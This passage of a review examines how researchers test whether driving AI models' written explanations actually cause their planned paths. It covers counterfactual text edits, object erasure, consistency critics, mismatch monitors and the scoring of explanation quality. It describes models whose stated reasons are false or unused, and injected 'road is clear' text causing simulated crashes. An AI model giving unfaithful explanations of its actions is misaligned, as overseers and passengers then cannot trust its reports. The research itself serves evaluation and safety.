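| Text replaced with "The road is clear" | 22 m | 12 m | 12 m |
| Pedestrian erased, new text omits the pedestrian | 24 m | 24 m | 12 m |

All three models pass the comparison, because each writes "slow down" and slows down. Model A acts on its text. Model B doesn't use its text to decide, but it does react to the pedestrian, so its stated reason is correct. Model C slows down for the van and would have done so without the pedestrian, so its stated reason is false.

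An auditor could accept Model B's explanation for this one stop. But nothing links B's words to its path, so its explanation could be wrong in the next scene. An engineer who wants to correct the car's driving by editing its text needs Model A.

Comparing a model's explanation with the path it drives can expose a false description of the manoeuvre, but it can't confirm the reason. Replacing the explanation with different text can miss a real influence if a clear view of an obstacle outweighs the new words. It can also suggest an influence that isn't there, because the model may react to unfamiliar wording rather than its meaning, so researchers need a paraphrase that keeps the original meaning as a control. Erasing an object from the image may leave a shadow or a smear, and even a perfect erasure can't distinguish Model A from Model B.

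### Changing the words

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) applied all three tests in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. They ran ORION on 799 scenes from the public DriveLM dataset, the two Alpamayo models on 349 recorded events from NVIDIA, and AutoVLA on both. They edited each model's own text and measured the average distance between matching points on the paths before and after the edit, then subtracted the movement that a paraphrase caused. For comparison, they also measured how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras.

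| Average movement of the path | AutoVLA | ORION | Alpamayo-R1 | Alpamayo 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text deleted | 0.67 m | 0.18 m | 0.22 m | 0.005 m |
| Decision rewritten to be wrong | 0.26 m | −0.02 m | 0.48 m | 0.64 m |
| Decision negated | 0.04 m | 0.11 m | 0.10 m | 0.60 m |
| Decision taken from another scene | 0.11 m | 0.02 m | 0.07 m | 0.48 m |
| Cameras blanked | 2.58 m | 2.41 m | 3.24 m | 3.28 m |

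The AutoVLA column uses the NVIDIA events. A negative figure means that the path moved less than it did with a paraphrase.

Deleting the text affected AutoVLA and ORION more than changing its meaning did. In Alpamayo 1.5, changing the meaning had the larger effect. A contradictory text moved the path by about half a metre, while deleting the text moved it hardly more than a paraphrase did. Alpamayo 1.5 therefore seems to depend very little on its own text for its usual path, although a different text can change that path.

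Manalu and colleagues call the link between reasoning and action weak, because even the largest effect of changing a text's meaning was only 19% of the effect of blanking the cameras. That is a demanding comparison, since a car that loses all camera input should plan very differently. Text stating the wrong decision moved the end of Alpamayo 1.5's path an average of 2.1 m more than a paraphrase did. A sideways shift of that size could put a car in the next lane, while the same shift along the lane might not matter, and the average doesn't separate the two.

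For the erasure test, the researchers removed objects that the models had cited, including 157 for Alpamayo 1.5. The new explanations no longer mentioned the missing objects, but the paths did not always follow them. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5 had proposed to nudge right around a stopped truck. With the truck gone, it proposed to nudge left because of another vehicle, yet its path stayed about the same, which is how Model C behaves. The finding rests on examples like this one, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

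### When agreement misleads

In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) at Uber AV Labs tested ORION and both Alpamayo models in CARLA, a driving simulator. They first checked whether the action stated in each text (speeding up, slowing down or holding speed) matched the speed the model commanded. ORION's text matched in 74% to 100% of cases, depending on the scene and the distance to the hazard. Alpamayo 1.5's match rate fell as low as 13% on the approach to a stopped car, partly because the model braked early and kept writing that it should slow down when it was already moving very slowly.

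Replacing the text reversed the ranking. On an empty road, text about a pedestrian or a stopped car shortened the path Alpamayo 1.5 planned for the next two seconds by 0.35 to 0.39 m, and text about accelerating lengthened it by 0.08 m. Reinserting the model's own text changed nothing, so these changes were not a side effect of the procedure. When the team inserted text about the imaginary stopped car at every step, the vehicle was 20 m behind its normal position after 5.9 seconds.

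ORION also reacted to inserted text, but not to its meaning:

| Text inserted into ORION | Steps with a shorter path | Average change over 3 s |
|---|---|---|
| A text ORION had written before braking | 81.9% | −0.44 m |
| The same words in random order | 81.4% | −0.43 m |
| The word "depicts", repeated | 90.4% | −0.85 m |

ORION's text and path therefore agree because both respond to the same images, so an auditor who relied on agreement alone would have trusted the wrong model.

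Alpamayo 1.5's text had three to five times as much effect as Alpamayo-R1's. Nguyen and colleagues credit reinforcement learning, which NVIDIA used to make the newer model's text and path more consistent. But Alpamayo 1.5 also has a stronger language model and more training data, so the comparison can't show whether reinforcement learning caused the difference.

A model's path can also match the direction named in its text even when the text has little influence on it. Manalu and colleagues report that AutoVLA's path ended on the stated side in 187 of 202 DriveLM scenes, although the content of its text had little effect on the path. Alpamayo 1.5's path ended on the stated side in 71 of 155, no better than chance.

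That second figure probably exaggerates the contradictions, because it depends only on whether the path ended to the left or right of the car's starting direction. On a road that bends right, a car can move left within its lane and still end up to the right of that direction. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) describes such a case. Alpamayo 1.5 wrote that it would nudge left around a trash bin, and its path ended 6.58 m to the right. But relative to the lane, the car had moved from 0.96 m right of the centre to 0.54 m left of it, as the text described.

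### Real reasons can be wrong

When a model's text influences its path, false text can cause a crash. Nguyen and colleagues put obstacles in front of Alpamayo 1.5 in the simulator. With the model's own text, the car stopped every time. When they inserted a text saying that the road was clear, the car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four, but it still stopped for a car blocking the lane.

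On an empty suburban road, the model's own text described speed bumps and animals that weren't there, and the car got stuck in all four trials. With inserted text about accelerating, it finished the route every time. The invented obstacles were probably a real cause of the stops, so the explanation was faithful to the decision even though it was wrong about the road. It would help an investigator understand why the car stopped, but it would mislead a passenger about what was on the road.

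These effects may be smaller on real streets. NVIDIA trained Alpamayo on real images, so CARLA's simulated images may have made the model rely more on words than it normally would. ORION's training data came from CARLA, so this caveat doesn't apply to the shuffled-word result.

A model can also give good answers about causes without planning accordingly. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten driving models and three general ones on 7,285 questions, such as whether the car would still have gone if the light had been red. The best model answered 70.6% correctly, and four scored below chance. Accuracy on the questions did not correlate significantly with the accuracy of the paths the models planned for altered scenes, though with so few models a moderate correlation could easily go undetected.

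### Training a model to give consistent reasons

In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) distinguish reasoning that improves driving from reasoning that reflects how the model decides. They compared the driving model Alpamayo before and after reinforcement learning in 200 scenes. After the training, its paths were often better even where its stated reasons were the same or worse.

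They then built Pinocchio, a small vision-language model that acts as a critic during training. The driving model writes a scene description, a justification and a manoeuvre before it plans a path, and Pinocchio estimates the probability that each of five links is consistent:

- camera image and scene description
- description and justification
- justification and manoeuvre
- manoeuvre and path
- justification and path

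The driving model's reward includes the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities, along with a term for path accuracy. If all five probabilities are 0.9, the sum is 5 × ln 0.9 = −0.53. If the last one drops to 0.1, because the model writes that the car must yield and then makes it accelerate, the sum falls to −2.72. One clear contradiction therefore lowers the reward far more than slight doubt about every link.

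The team trained on American scenes and tested on about 20,000 German ones:

| Reward during reinforcement learning | Path error | All five links consistent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.12 m | 27.7% |
| Path accuracy | 4.17 m | 43.4% |
| Similarity to expert reasoning, scored by an AI judge | 4.28 m | 57.5% |
| Pinocchio and path accuracy | 4.32 m | 61.4% |

Pinocchio was much more consistent, but its path error was about 15 cm higher. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro supplied the labels used to train Pinocchio and also graded the final test, so some of the gain in consistency may come from learning patterns particular to Gemini's judgments. Those judgments matched the majority of human annotators on 87% to 95% of examples, depending on the link.

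A larger problem is that consistency doesn't establish faithfulness. Foutter and colleagues show that a model that really derives its path from its text must pass all five checks, assuming a perfect critic. They acknowledge that the reverse doesn't hold. Model B in the van scene would pass every check while ignoring its text.

The paper came closer to a causal test by painting hazards, such as fires and falling cyclists, into 66 scenes. The Pinocchio-trained model responded appropriately in both text and path in 7.6% of them (about five scenes), compared with 4.6% (about three) for Alpamayo 1.5. The paper presents this as a 1.6-fold improvement, but it is a difference of about two scenes, and both models failed to respond properly to nearly all the hazards.

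### Checking the text on the road

A text that has no influence on the car's path could still serve as a warning if the car is more likely to be in trouble when it departs from the plan in the text. Yu and colleagues tested this on 150 pairs of texts and paths that Alpamayo 1.5 produced in simulations built from real drives.

They first judged the texts without looking at the paths. They found 50 of the 150 unreliable, 43 of them for citing something the images didn't support. Of the 75 texts about keeping to the lane, 61 were reliable, compared with only 16 of the 42 about changing lanes.

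Among the 100 reliable texts, 26 came with a path that didn't carry out the stated manoeuvre. Seven of those 26 paths were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 that matched. The sample deliberately covered many kinds of scene, and one person labelled most of it, so these are not rates for ordinary driving. Still, the difference suggests that it is worth raising an alarm when the text and path don't match.

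The team then had language models look for the mismatches. With only the path's coordinates, Claude Opus 5.5 found 18 of the 26 mismatches and raised 15 false alarms. When it was also given the path's position relative to the lane, it found 21 and raised four false alarms.

Speed is an obstacle to checking every plan, because Alpamayo 1.5 makes a new one every tenth of a second. When given lane positions, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash also caught 21 mismatches, with seven false alarms, but a typical check took 3.75 seconds. A faster model, Jev 1.14, took about 0.1 seconds and caught 23 mismatches, but raised 22 false alarms. Checking fewer plans might be enough, since successive plans overlap.

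Also, people filtered out unreliable texts in this experiment, but a car would have to do that by itself. No such monitor can catch an unsafe plan that the text describes accurately.

### Learning from a planner's own trace

Driving models usually train on reasons that human annotators or language models wrote after the fact. In *Neuro-Symbolic Drive*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) took the reasons from rule-based planners instead. They ran three planners in simulation, including IDM and PDM-Closed, and recorded which constraints applied, which candidate paths each planner rejected and why, and which path it chose. For each type of scene, they used the planner that had driven it best.

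Software then turned each record into a text with four parts: the scene, the active constraint, the candidates and the decision. Qwen3.5-4B, a language model with about 4 billion weights, learned to take camera images and produce this text, followed by the planner's path. The dataset held 77,558 examples from 520 scenarios.

| Training text | Path error, three cameras | Path error, eight cameras |
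|---|---|---|
| None | 0.47 m | 0.54 m |
| Concise trace | 0.28 m | 0.27 m |
| Detailed trace | 0.26 m | 0.26 m |

The error is the average distance between the model's path and the planner's over three seconds. The fall from 0.47 to 0.26 m therefore means the model copied the planner more closely. It doesn't show that the model drove better, because the model never controlled a car in this test, and earlier nuPlan experiments found that accuracy in predicting a path is a poor indicator of how well a model drives.

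The planner's trace is faithful because it records the steps the planner used to choose its path. Gao and colleagues argue that training a model on these traces couples the model's reasoning to its motion "by construction", but the construction guarantees this only for the planner. Suppose the planner rejects the fast path and chooses a slow one whenever a cyclist is ahead. The model can learn to write "fast path rejected: cyclist" when it detects a cyclist, and separately learn to plan a slow path when it detects one. It would match every training example without using the sentence to choose the path.

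The network could ignore the trace when it decodes a path and still have a lower error, because learning to write the trace may have taught it to notice cyclists. The experiments compare cameras, levels of detail and choices of planner, but none of them changes the text that a trained model acts on, so they don't test whether the path depends on that text.

A suitable test would keep the images of the cyclist, replace the trace with "no active constraint: fast path chosen", and check how the model's path changes. Because the teacher is a program, researchers could also rerun it without the cyclist to find exactly how the path should change. Suppose its path covers 10 m with the cyclist and 22 m without. If the edited text lengthens the model's path from 10 m to 11 m, that is only 1/12, or about 8%, of the expected change. If the path lengthens to 19 m, that is 75%.

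Paraphrasing and shuffling the traces would show whether the meaning of the words caused the movement. Researchers could then delete the cyclist from the simulation itself, which leaves no smears or shadows, and compare the model's new text and path with the planner's. A model that passed both tests across many kinds of scene would have learned to act on the planner's reasons as well as to use its wording.

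## How is the quality of a driving explanation scored?

Most published scores for driving explanations come from comparing an explanation with one that a person wrote, asking readers what they think of it, or checking whether it helps them predict what the car will do. Researchers can also test whether a model's words affect its driving by changing the words, but this is more complicated.

These methods can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Take the car that waits behind the delivery van because an oncoming car leaves it too little time to pass. Suppose an observer has written a reference explanation: "The car is waiting because a vehicle is coming towards it." Two systems then explain the same stop:

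- Fluent, wrong cause: "The car is waiting because a pedestrian is walking towards it."
- Clumsy, right cause: "Other car come, no room pass van, so wait."

| Method | Fluent, wrong cause | Clumsy, right cause |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap with the reference (BLEU-4) | 53 out of 100 | 0 out of 100 |
| Grader trained to compare meanings | Probably "incorrect" | Probably "correct" |
| Satisfaction questionnaire | Probably high | Probably low |
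| Task test: would the car go if the oncoming car vanished? | Reader wrongly answers no | Reader correctly answers yes |
| Large language model with a list of criteria | Low for the cause, high for style | High for the cause, low for completeness |

Only the BLEU scores are actual calculations. The other entries are what one would expect from the way each method works.

### Matching the words

BLEU measures how many of an explanation's word sequences also occur in the reference. BLEU-4 uses sequences of one to four words. The fluent sentence shares 9 of its 11 words with the reference, 6 of its 10 two-word sequences, 4 of its 9 three-word sequences and 3 of its 8 four-word sequences. Multiplying these four fractions and taking the fourth root gives 0.53. The clumsy sentence shares only the word "car", so it scores zero. METEOR and CIDEr also compare wording, but METEOR accounts for how much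 of the reference the explanation covers, and CIDEr gives less weight to words common throughout the dataset.

In *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2018), Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues used all three measures on BDD-X, a dataset they built from 6,984 dashcam videos of about 40 seconds each. Online workers imagined they were driving instructors and wrote down what each driver did and why. Researchers still use the dataset, and *X-Blocks* (2026) calls it a benchmark for explainable vehicles.

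But people drove all the cars in BDD-X, so the dataset contains no planner decisions to explain. The workers who wrote the explanations weren't the drivers either, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the reference explanations are observers' rationalisations. A high score therefore means that a system's explanation resembles what an observer would write.

A reason from the wrong video can still resemble the reference, because a reason such as "the light is red" fits many stops. Kim and colleagues compared the reasons two workers gave for the same clip when both had described the car's action in identical words. These reasons scored 201 against each other on CIDEr, which can exceed 100. A reason taken from a different video with the same action scored 137, about two-thirds as much.

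Human judges didn't always agree with the word-overlap scores. Kim and colleagues compared two versions of their system. The first wrote its text from the image regions the driving network had focused on, and the second chose its own regions. The first version scored higher on BLEU-4, by 7.1 to 6.5. Three people then rated explanations for 250 clips from 1 (correct and specific) to 4 (major error), and an explanation counted as correct if at least two of them gave it a 1 or 2. Here the first version did slightly worse, with 62.4% correct compared with 64.0%, a difference of only four clips. Neither measure tested whether the text drew on the same information as the driving, which was the difference between the two versions.

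### Comparing the meaning

A trained grader can recognise that two differently worded answers mean the same thing. *LingoQA* (Marcu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) trained a small language model, Lingo-Judge, on driving answers that people had marked correct or incorrect. Given a question, a human answer and a system's answer, it estimates the probability that the system's answer is correct. Each question has two human answers, so Lingo-Judge compares the system's answer with each, and the higher probability is used. *V3LMA* (2025) used Lingo-Judge as its main measure.

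Marcu and colleagues also scored answers with CIDEr and asked GPT-4 to grade them from 0 to 5. The table gives four of their examples, some shortened.

| Human answer | System's answer | CIDEr | GPT-4 | Lingo-Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop, red light | Stopping because the lights to go straight are red | 19 | 5 | 0.95 |
| Slow down, stationary van in front | Decelerating because of the stationary truck ahead | 35 | 5 | 0.96 |
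| The lights are green | The lights are red | 329 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Don't accelerate: a vehicle ahead is stopping | Don't accelerate: already at the speed limit | 178 | 3 | 0.31 |

The last answer recommends the right action for the wrong reason. CIDEr scored it far above the two correct explanations, while Lingo-Judge marked it incorrect. GPT-4 gave it 3 out of 5, perhaps because its instructions were to "show empathy for the students" and reward partly correct answers. With stricter instructions, it might have scored much lower.

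Lingo-Judge works best on short answers in the style of its training data. Marcu and colleagues found that people accepted 17.7% of the often long-winded answers from the model Fuyu, while Lingo-Judge gave Fuyu a score of 45.4%. Lingo-Judge might also score the clumsy sentence about the van wrongly, since few people write like that.

A language model that received no images scored 38.8% after training on the dataset. It could only guess from the questions and how people usually answer them, so a moderate score is weak evidence that a system has understood the scene.

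### Asking readers if they are satisfied

*Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) separates two kinds of judgment. Researchers who didn't build the system should judge an explanation's "goodness" by checking it against a list of desirable properties. Users rate their "satisfaction" with the explanation after working with the system, and the paper defines satisfaction as how well they feel they understand the system.

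Their draft satisfaction scale had nine statements, including that the explanation has enough detail, seems complete, and helps the user judge when to trust the system. None of them is about whether the explanation is true, which a passenger usually couldn't know.

To test whether the scale separates good explanations from bad ones, Hoffman and colleagues asked eight people to rate explanations of things such as cruise control. The good ones averaged 42.75 points and the bad ones 30.00, a large difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. But the bad explanations were sparse and contained irrelevant details and some false statements, so the result doesn't show that the scale would detect a false cause in a well-written sentence.

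*XEQ Scale for Evaluating XAI Experience Quality* (2024) describes another questionnaire, the System Causability Scale, which has ten statements with five possible answers each. It has been validated only in one small pilot study in medicine.

Satisfaction falls when people can see that an explanation is wrong. In *What Did My Car Say?*, Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024) showed 232 people videos of a simulated self-driving car. Each person watched nine scenarios three times, once with an accurate explanation, once with one that gave the wrong reason, and once with one that was wrong about both the action and the reason. Errors lowered both satisfaction and confidence in the car's driving ability, even though the car drove identically in all three versions.

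Viewers could compare those explanations with the video and with two other explanations of the same scene. A passenger in a car behind the van would hear only one, and if it fluently mentioned a pedestrian and one happened to be nearby, the passenger would see no reason to doubt it.

### Testing what readers can predict

A task test measures whether an explanation helps someone with a task, such as predicting the car's next action. In *Building Mental Models through Preview of Autopilot Behaviors* (2021), ten volunteers watched three-minute videos to learn when a simulated car would change lanes. Five saw a preview, produced by a stand-in for the autopilot, of the actions the car might take and their effects. The other five saw only arrows marking the lane changes the car made. The average timing error was 0.67 with the preview and 1.09 without it.

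The paper reports this difference as significant, with a t-value of 2.69. But its published averages and standard deviations give a t-value of about 2.1, which falls just short of the usual threshold for significance with ten people.

In a study of 120 people, Kenny and colleagues used track tests in which the safety driver had at first misunderstood why the car stopped. They asked participants how much they agreed with the driver's mistaken theory. They didn't ask about the correct theory because the explanation practically stated it, so people might have agreed without understanding it.

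Good predictions don't prove that an explanation is faithful. "The car stops near pedestrians" may predict most stops on a busy street even if the planner is reacting to parked cars. The test has to include scenes where only one of the two possible causes is present, such as parked cars with nobody near them.

Understanding an explanation may not improve safety, which depends on how a person acts on it. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, 2025) describes three levels of evaluation: satisfaction, comprehension, and how well the person and the AI perform together. It also cites an argument that neither satisfaction nor comprehension predicts joint performance well. For a safety driver, the most relevant measure would be how reliably the driver takes over when necessary, and only then.

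### The DriveLMM-o1 score, step by step

An LLM judge is a large language model that grades another system's output. *DriveLMM-o1* (Ishaq, Lahoud and colleagues, 2025) uses one to score step-by-step reasoning about traffic scenes. Its test has more than 4,600 questions on perception, prediction and planning, based on recorded scenes from the nuScenes dataset. GPT-4o drafted the reference reasoning and answers, and human annotators corrected them.

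Chen, Jia and Zhong (2026), in *Drive by Hindsight and Foresight*, print the full instructions from the official scoring program. For each question, the judge receives three pieces of text:

1. the question,
2. the reference reasoning steps and final answer, and
3. the system's response.

It receives no camera images and no planned path. The judge then scores the response from 1 to 10 on each of twelve criteria. Ishaq and colleagues took seven of these from an earlier benchmark and added the five marked with an asterisk.

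| Criterion | What earns 9–10 | What earns 1–2 |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness-Step | All steps match the reference | Most steps are incorrect |
| Informativeness-Step | Almost all critical information | Little relevant reasoning |
| Risk Assessment Accuracy* | Key dangers found and prioritised | Key dangers missed or misidentified |
| Traffic Rule Adherence* | Fully legal and safe | Highly unsafe driving recommended |
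| Scene Awareness and Object Understanding* | All relevant objects understood | Key objects misidentified or ignored |
| Repetition-Token | No redundancy | So much repetition that the reasoning is unclear |
| Hallucination | Nothing invented | Mostly invented |
| Semantic Coverage-Step | Nearly complete coverage | Very poor coverage |
| Commonsense Reasoning | Strong common sense | No basic driving sense |
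| Missing Step | No critical step missing | Highly incomplete |
| Relevance* | Specific to the scene | Largely irrelevant |
| Missing Details* | Comprehensive | Necessary details mostly absent |

Under the instructions, a score of 7–8 broadly means minor faults, 5–6 means some important ones, and 3–4 means many. A high score is always good, so a response with no hallucinations gets a 10 for "Hallucination".

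The program averages the twelve scores for each response, averages the results over all the questions, and multiplies by ten. The lowest possible result is therefore 10 out of 100. The judge also gives an overall score, but Chen and colleagues recalculate the average because the judge's figure sometimes doesn't match its twelve scores.

All twelve criteria count equally, so losing six points for repetition lowers a response's average as much as losing six for misjudging the main danger. Suppose a response invents a pedestrian and gets 2 for both risk assessment and hallucination, but 9 for everything else. Its average is (2 × 2 + 10 × 9) ÷ 12 = 7.8, or 78 out of 100, which is higher than GPT-4o's average of 72.5 in the original tests. Four of the criteria (informativeness, semantic coverage, missing steps and missing details) also measure much the same thing, so an explanation can lose points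 four times for being short, even though a passenger might prefer a short one.

Other LLM judges use different weights. In *Hint-AD* (2024), GPT-3.5 could award up to 60 points, including 15 for what caused the driving behaviour. The program then converted the total to a score out of ten, so an explanation that lost only those 15 points would still get 7.5.

A high reasoning score doesn't guarantee correct answers. In the comparison by Chen and colleagues, the model Qwen3-VL-8B scored 77.8 for reasoning and answered 55.5% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. The older, larger Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 65.7 for reasoning but answered 61.3% correctly.

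Scores can also depend on which model grades the responses. Ishaq and colleagues used GPT-4o to draft the references and grade the responses, and it was also one of the models they tested. They trained their own model on reasoning that GPT-4o had drafted, which was checked less than the test questions were. Some of that model's lead over GPT-4o (75.2 compared with 72.5) may therefore come from writing in the style of the references. Chen and colleagues used a smaller judge, GPT-4o-mini, which they describe as the official program's default, but their table repeats the scores from the original paper. If the original judge really was GPT-4o, the table mixes scores from two judges.

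"Faithfulness-Step" is a misleading name, because the metric measures agreement with the reference, not with the process that produced the decision. Suppose two cars wait behind the van and both output "Waiting for an oncoming car." The first car's planner waited because of an oncoming car. The second car's planner misclassified the van as a queue of traffic and would have waited even if no car were coming. Only the first explanation is faithful, but the judge receives the same three texts in both cases and has no basis for scoring them differently. No wording of the criteria could fix this, because those texts don't show why the planner waited.

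### Explanations that nobody scored

Some researchers publish explanations without scoring them, as Braoui, Bouali and Farhi do in *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026). In their simulation, a passenger can ask a taxi to drive fast, drive comfortably or stop. They call their system a hybrid, but it combines networks trained by reinforcement learning with language models, not with a rule-based planner. One language model interprets the request, a second decides whether the car's behaviour needs explaining, and a third writes the explanation.

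Only the first language model was scored. It interpreted 32 of 33 requests correctly, mistaking a request to stop for a request for comfort. Braoui and colleagues judged the explanations only by discussing examples, without independent raters, a scale or a set number of items. They say this is because there are no standard automatic measures.

A simple check could have caught the error in one of those examples. The car told its passenger that it was accelerating "to smoothly merge with traffic ahead", but the simulated road had only one lane in each direction, and the car could change its speed but not its lane.

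The language model that wrote this received the passenger's request, the car's action and a summary of the surroundings, with instructions to name the most safety-relevant factor nearby. It received no information about how the driving network chose that action, so its explanations are post-hoc by design. The network has only eight numbers as input, including the distance to the next traffic light. Braoui and colleagues could have changed that distance and checked whether the car still slowed down.

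### Scores for rule-based and hybrid systems

Published explainability ratings for rule-based planners are hard to find. Most ratings are for learned systems, such as the system in *UniDrive* (2026). The table compares that system with the closest available rule-based and hybrid examples.

| Source | System explained | Who judged | Items and scale | Did the judges know the system? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
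| *Building Mental Models through Preview of Autopilot Behaviors* | Controller that plans by an explicit formula | 10 volunteers | One video each; error in predicted timing | Each person saw one type of display |
| Chen and colleagues | Language model that calls measuring tools | GPT-4o-mini | 4,634 responses; 12 criteria, 1 to 10 | No, it received no system names |
| *UniDrive* | Learned model | 25 licensed drivers | Choice between two explanations on three criteria | Systems appeared in random order |

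The first system is the closest to a rule-based planner, but its score measures how well people learned from a preview, not the quality of a stated reason. The second is only loosely a hybrid. Its language model can call tools that measure distances or look up lane markings, but it answers questions and doesn't drive. Chen and colleagues report a reasoning score of 80.0 for it, against 79.7 for the best earlier system, and treat the two scores as equal.

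In *UniDrive*, drivers chose the explanation they found more useful, accurate and trustworthy. Their choices show which of two systems people prefer, but both explanations could be wrong about why the car acted as it did. These scores also can't be compared with each other, so we can't use them to tell whether rule-based systems give better explanations than learned ones.

Rule-based planners make a better kind of score possible, because an explanation can be compared with the planner's own record of its decision. The traces that Gao and colleagues used for training could serve as this record. For the stop behind the van, a trace would contain the decision "wait", the oncoming car, and the unmet condition that the oncoming lane be free for eight seconds.

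A grader could give one point for each of these three items. The fluent sentence would get one point, for the decision. The clumsy sentence would get all three if the grader accepted "no room pass van" as a description of the failed condition. This score would measure whether the explanation matched what the planner did, not what an observer assumed. It would still not detect errors in perception. If the "oncoming car" in the trace was really a reflection in a shop window, an explanation that repeated the mistake would get full marks.

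## What can a rating out of ten support?

Ratings of driving explanations out of ten are ordinal, which means that their values have an order but no known distances between them. If a judge gives one explanation an 8 and another a 4, the judge prefers the first, but we can't conclude that it is twice as good, or even that the step from 4 to 5 is as large as the step from 7 to 8. Averages, however, depend on these distances as well as the order.

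### The same preferences with different labels

Suppose three judges each rate one explanation from system A and one from system B:

| System | Ratings | Mean | Mean of the squared ratings | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 25 | 5 |
| B | 2, 4, 8 | 4.67 | 28 | 4 |

A has the higher mean. But squaring the ratings turns 2, 4, 5 and 8 into 4, 16, 25 and 64, which are in the same order, and B then has the higher mean. The judges would have expressed the same preferences with either set of numbers, and we can't tell from their ratings which set has the right distances.

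*On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) proposes this kind of test for interval scales, which are scales with equal steps. If a scale still serves its purpose after someone squares its values, it isn't an interval scale. Temperature in degrees Celsius is an interval scale. The steps from 10 to 20 and from 20 to 30 degrees are equal, but squaring the values gives 100, 400 and 900, which are not equally spaced.

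Stevens thought that, strictly speaking, researchers should summarise ordinal data with medians and percentiles, not means and standard deviations. Williams (2021) explains in *Levels of measurement and statistical analyses* that this is because a conclusion shouldn't depend on an arbitrary choice of labels. The median meets this requirement in this example, since A has the higher median both before squaring (5 to 4) and after (25 to 16).

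But Stevens didn't want to ban means, because they often led to useful results. The error depends on how unequal the steps between ratings are. He advised caution, especially in drawing conclusions.

Medians can mislead too, because they reflect only the middle ratings. System B's median would still be 4 if its worst rating were 1 instead of 2. Schnuerch, Haaf and colleagues recommend comparing whole distributions first in *Meaningful Comparisons With Ordinal-Scale Items* (2022). At each point on the scale, the researcher compares the two systems' shares of ratings at or below that point. If one system's share is never higher than the other's, and is lower somewhere, that system has "stochastic dominance", and its mean is higher under any labels that keep the order.

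Neither A nor B dominates. A's ratings are all above 4 but no higher than 5, while B has two ratings of 4 or lower and one above 5. When distributions cross like this, some labels will put A ahead and others will put B ahead. We can report that A is more consistent and that B has both the best and the worst rating.

### The case for using averages anyway

Many researchers average ratings and compare the averages with a t-test, as Kenny and colleagues did in their study of CW-Net. The test compares the gap between two averages with the gap that random variation would produce.

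Some researchers defend this practice. *Analyzing and Interpreting Data From Likert-Type Scales* (a Likert scale usually runs from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree") describes a review of the controversy by Geoff Norman, an expert on research methods in medical education. Norman used real and simulated data to argue that t-tests and similar methods work with ordinal ratings and are generally more robust than the alternatives. *The reliability of parametric methods in the case of rating scales*, a simulation study, also favours these methods, finding that they lose only a little of their ability to detect differences, which researchers can make up for with larger samples.

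However, a test can be reliable about the average of the labels and still mislead people about quality. Liddell and Kruschke (2018), in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, show that treating ratings as ordinary numbers can lead researchers to find a difference where none exists, miss a real one, or reverse the order of two groups. The practice is very common. They checked every article that mentioned "Likert" in three psychology journals, and all those that analysed ordinal data had treated it this way.

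Collecting more ratings of the same kind doesn't solve the problem. Liddell and Kruschke found that averaging several ordinal ratings didn't reduce it. Williams points out that adding up ratings may make the distribution of their totals more bell-shaped, but it doesn't provide a way to compare the distances between ratings.

### Estimating a hidden quality

Liddell and Kruschke recommend the ordered-probit model instead. It assumes that each explanation has a hidden quality on a continuous scale, and that judges divide this scale into ratings at certain thresholds. An explanation gets a 7 if its quality falls between the threshold separating 6 from 7 and the one separating 7 from 8. The model estimates the distances between thresholds from the data instead of assuming that they are equal.

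The probability of rating k is:

P(rating = k) = Φ((τₖ − μ) ÷ σ) − Φ((τₖ₋₁ − μ) ÷ σ)

Here μ is the system's average hidden quality, σ is how much that quality varies, and τₖ is the threshold between ratings k and k + 1. Φ(x) is the probability that a value from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is below x. For the lowest rating the second term is 0, and for the highest the first term is 1.

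In an example from a tutorial by Bürkner and Vuorre (2019), a rating covers the range of hidden quality between thresholds at −1 and 1. With an average of μ = 0 and a spread of σ = 1, the probability of that rating is Φ(1) − Φ(−1) = 0.84 − 0.16 = 0.68. A ten-point scale has nine thresholds, which software estimates together with the systems' averages and spreads. Hidden quality has no natural unit, so the software usually first sets one system's average to 0 and its spread to 1.

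The formula also shows how averages can mislead. Suppose a five-point scale has thresholds at −2, −1, 0 and 1, and one system's explanations are similar in quality while another's vary widely.

| System | Hidden average | Hidden spread | Average rating | Error if the average rating is taken at face value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 1.0 | 1 | 4.32 | – |
| Erratic | 1.0 | 2 | 3.97 | False difference |
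| Erratic, slightly better | 1.3 | 2 | 4.13 | Reversal |
| Erratic, much better | 1.7 | 2 | 4.32 | Missed difference |

The scale's maximum of 5 puts the erratic system at a disadvantage. An outstanding explanation gets the same 5 as a good one, while a bad explanation lowers the average by several points.

A system with a higher hidden average may still be the worse choice for a car. In the reversal, the erratic system gets the lowest rating for about 5% of its explanations, compared with about 0.1% for the steady one, so a regulator might reasonably prefer the steady system.

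Ordered-probit models can also detect smaller differences. Howcroft and Rieser (2021), in *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?*, simulated experiments that compared two text-writing systems. An ordinal model with 50 texts detected true differences about as often as an ordinary linear model with 100. However, they generated the ratings from an ordinal model, which gives that kind of model an advantage. How much it would help with real ratings depends on how well its assumptions fit them.

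Their version also allows for generous and harsh raters, and for texts that everyone rates highly. But no model can make up for a tiny sample. The six ratings of systems A and B are too few to estimate nine thresholds, and A's three identical ratings give almost no information about how much its quality varies.

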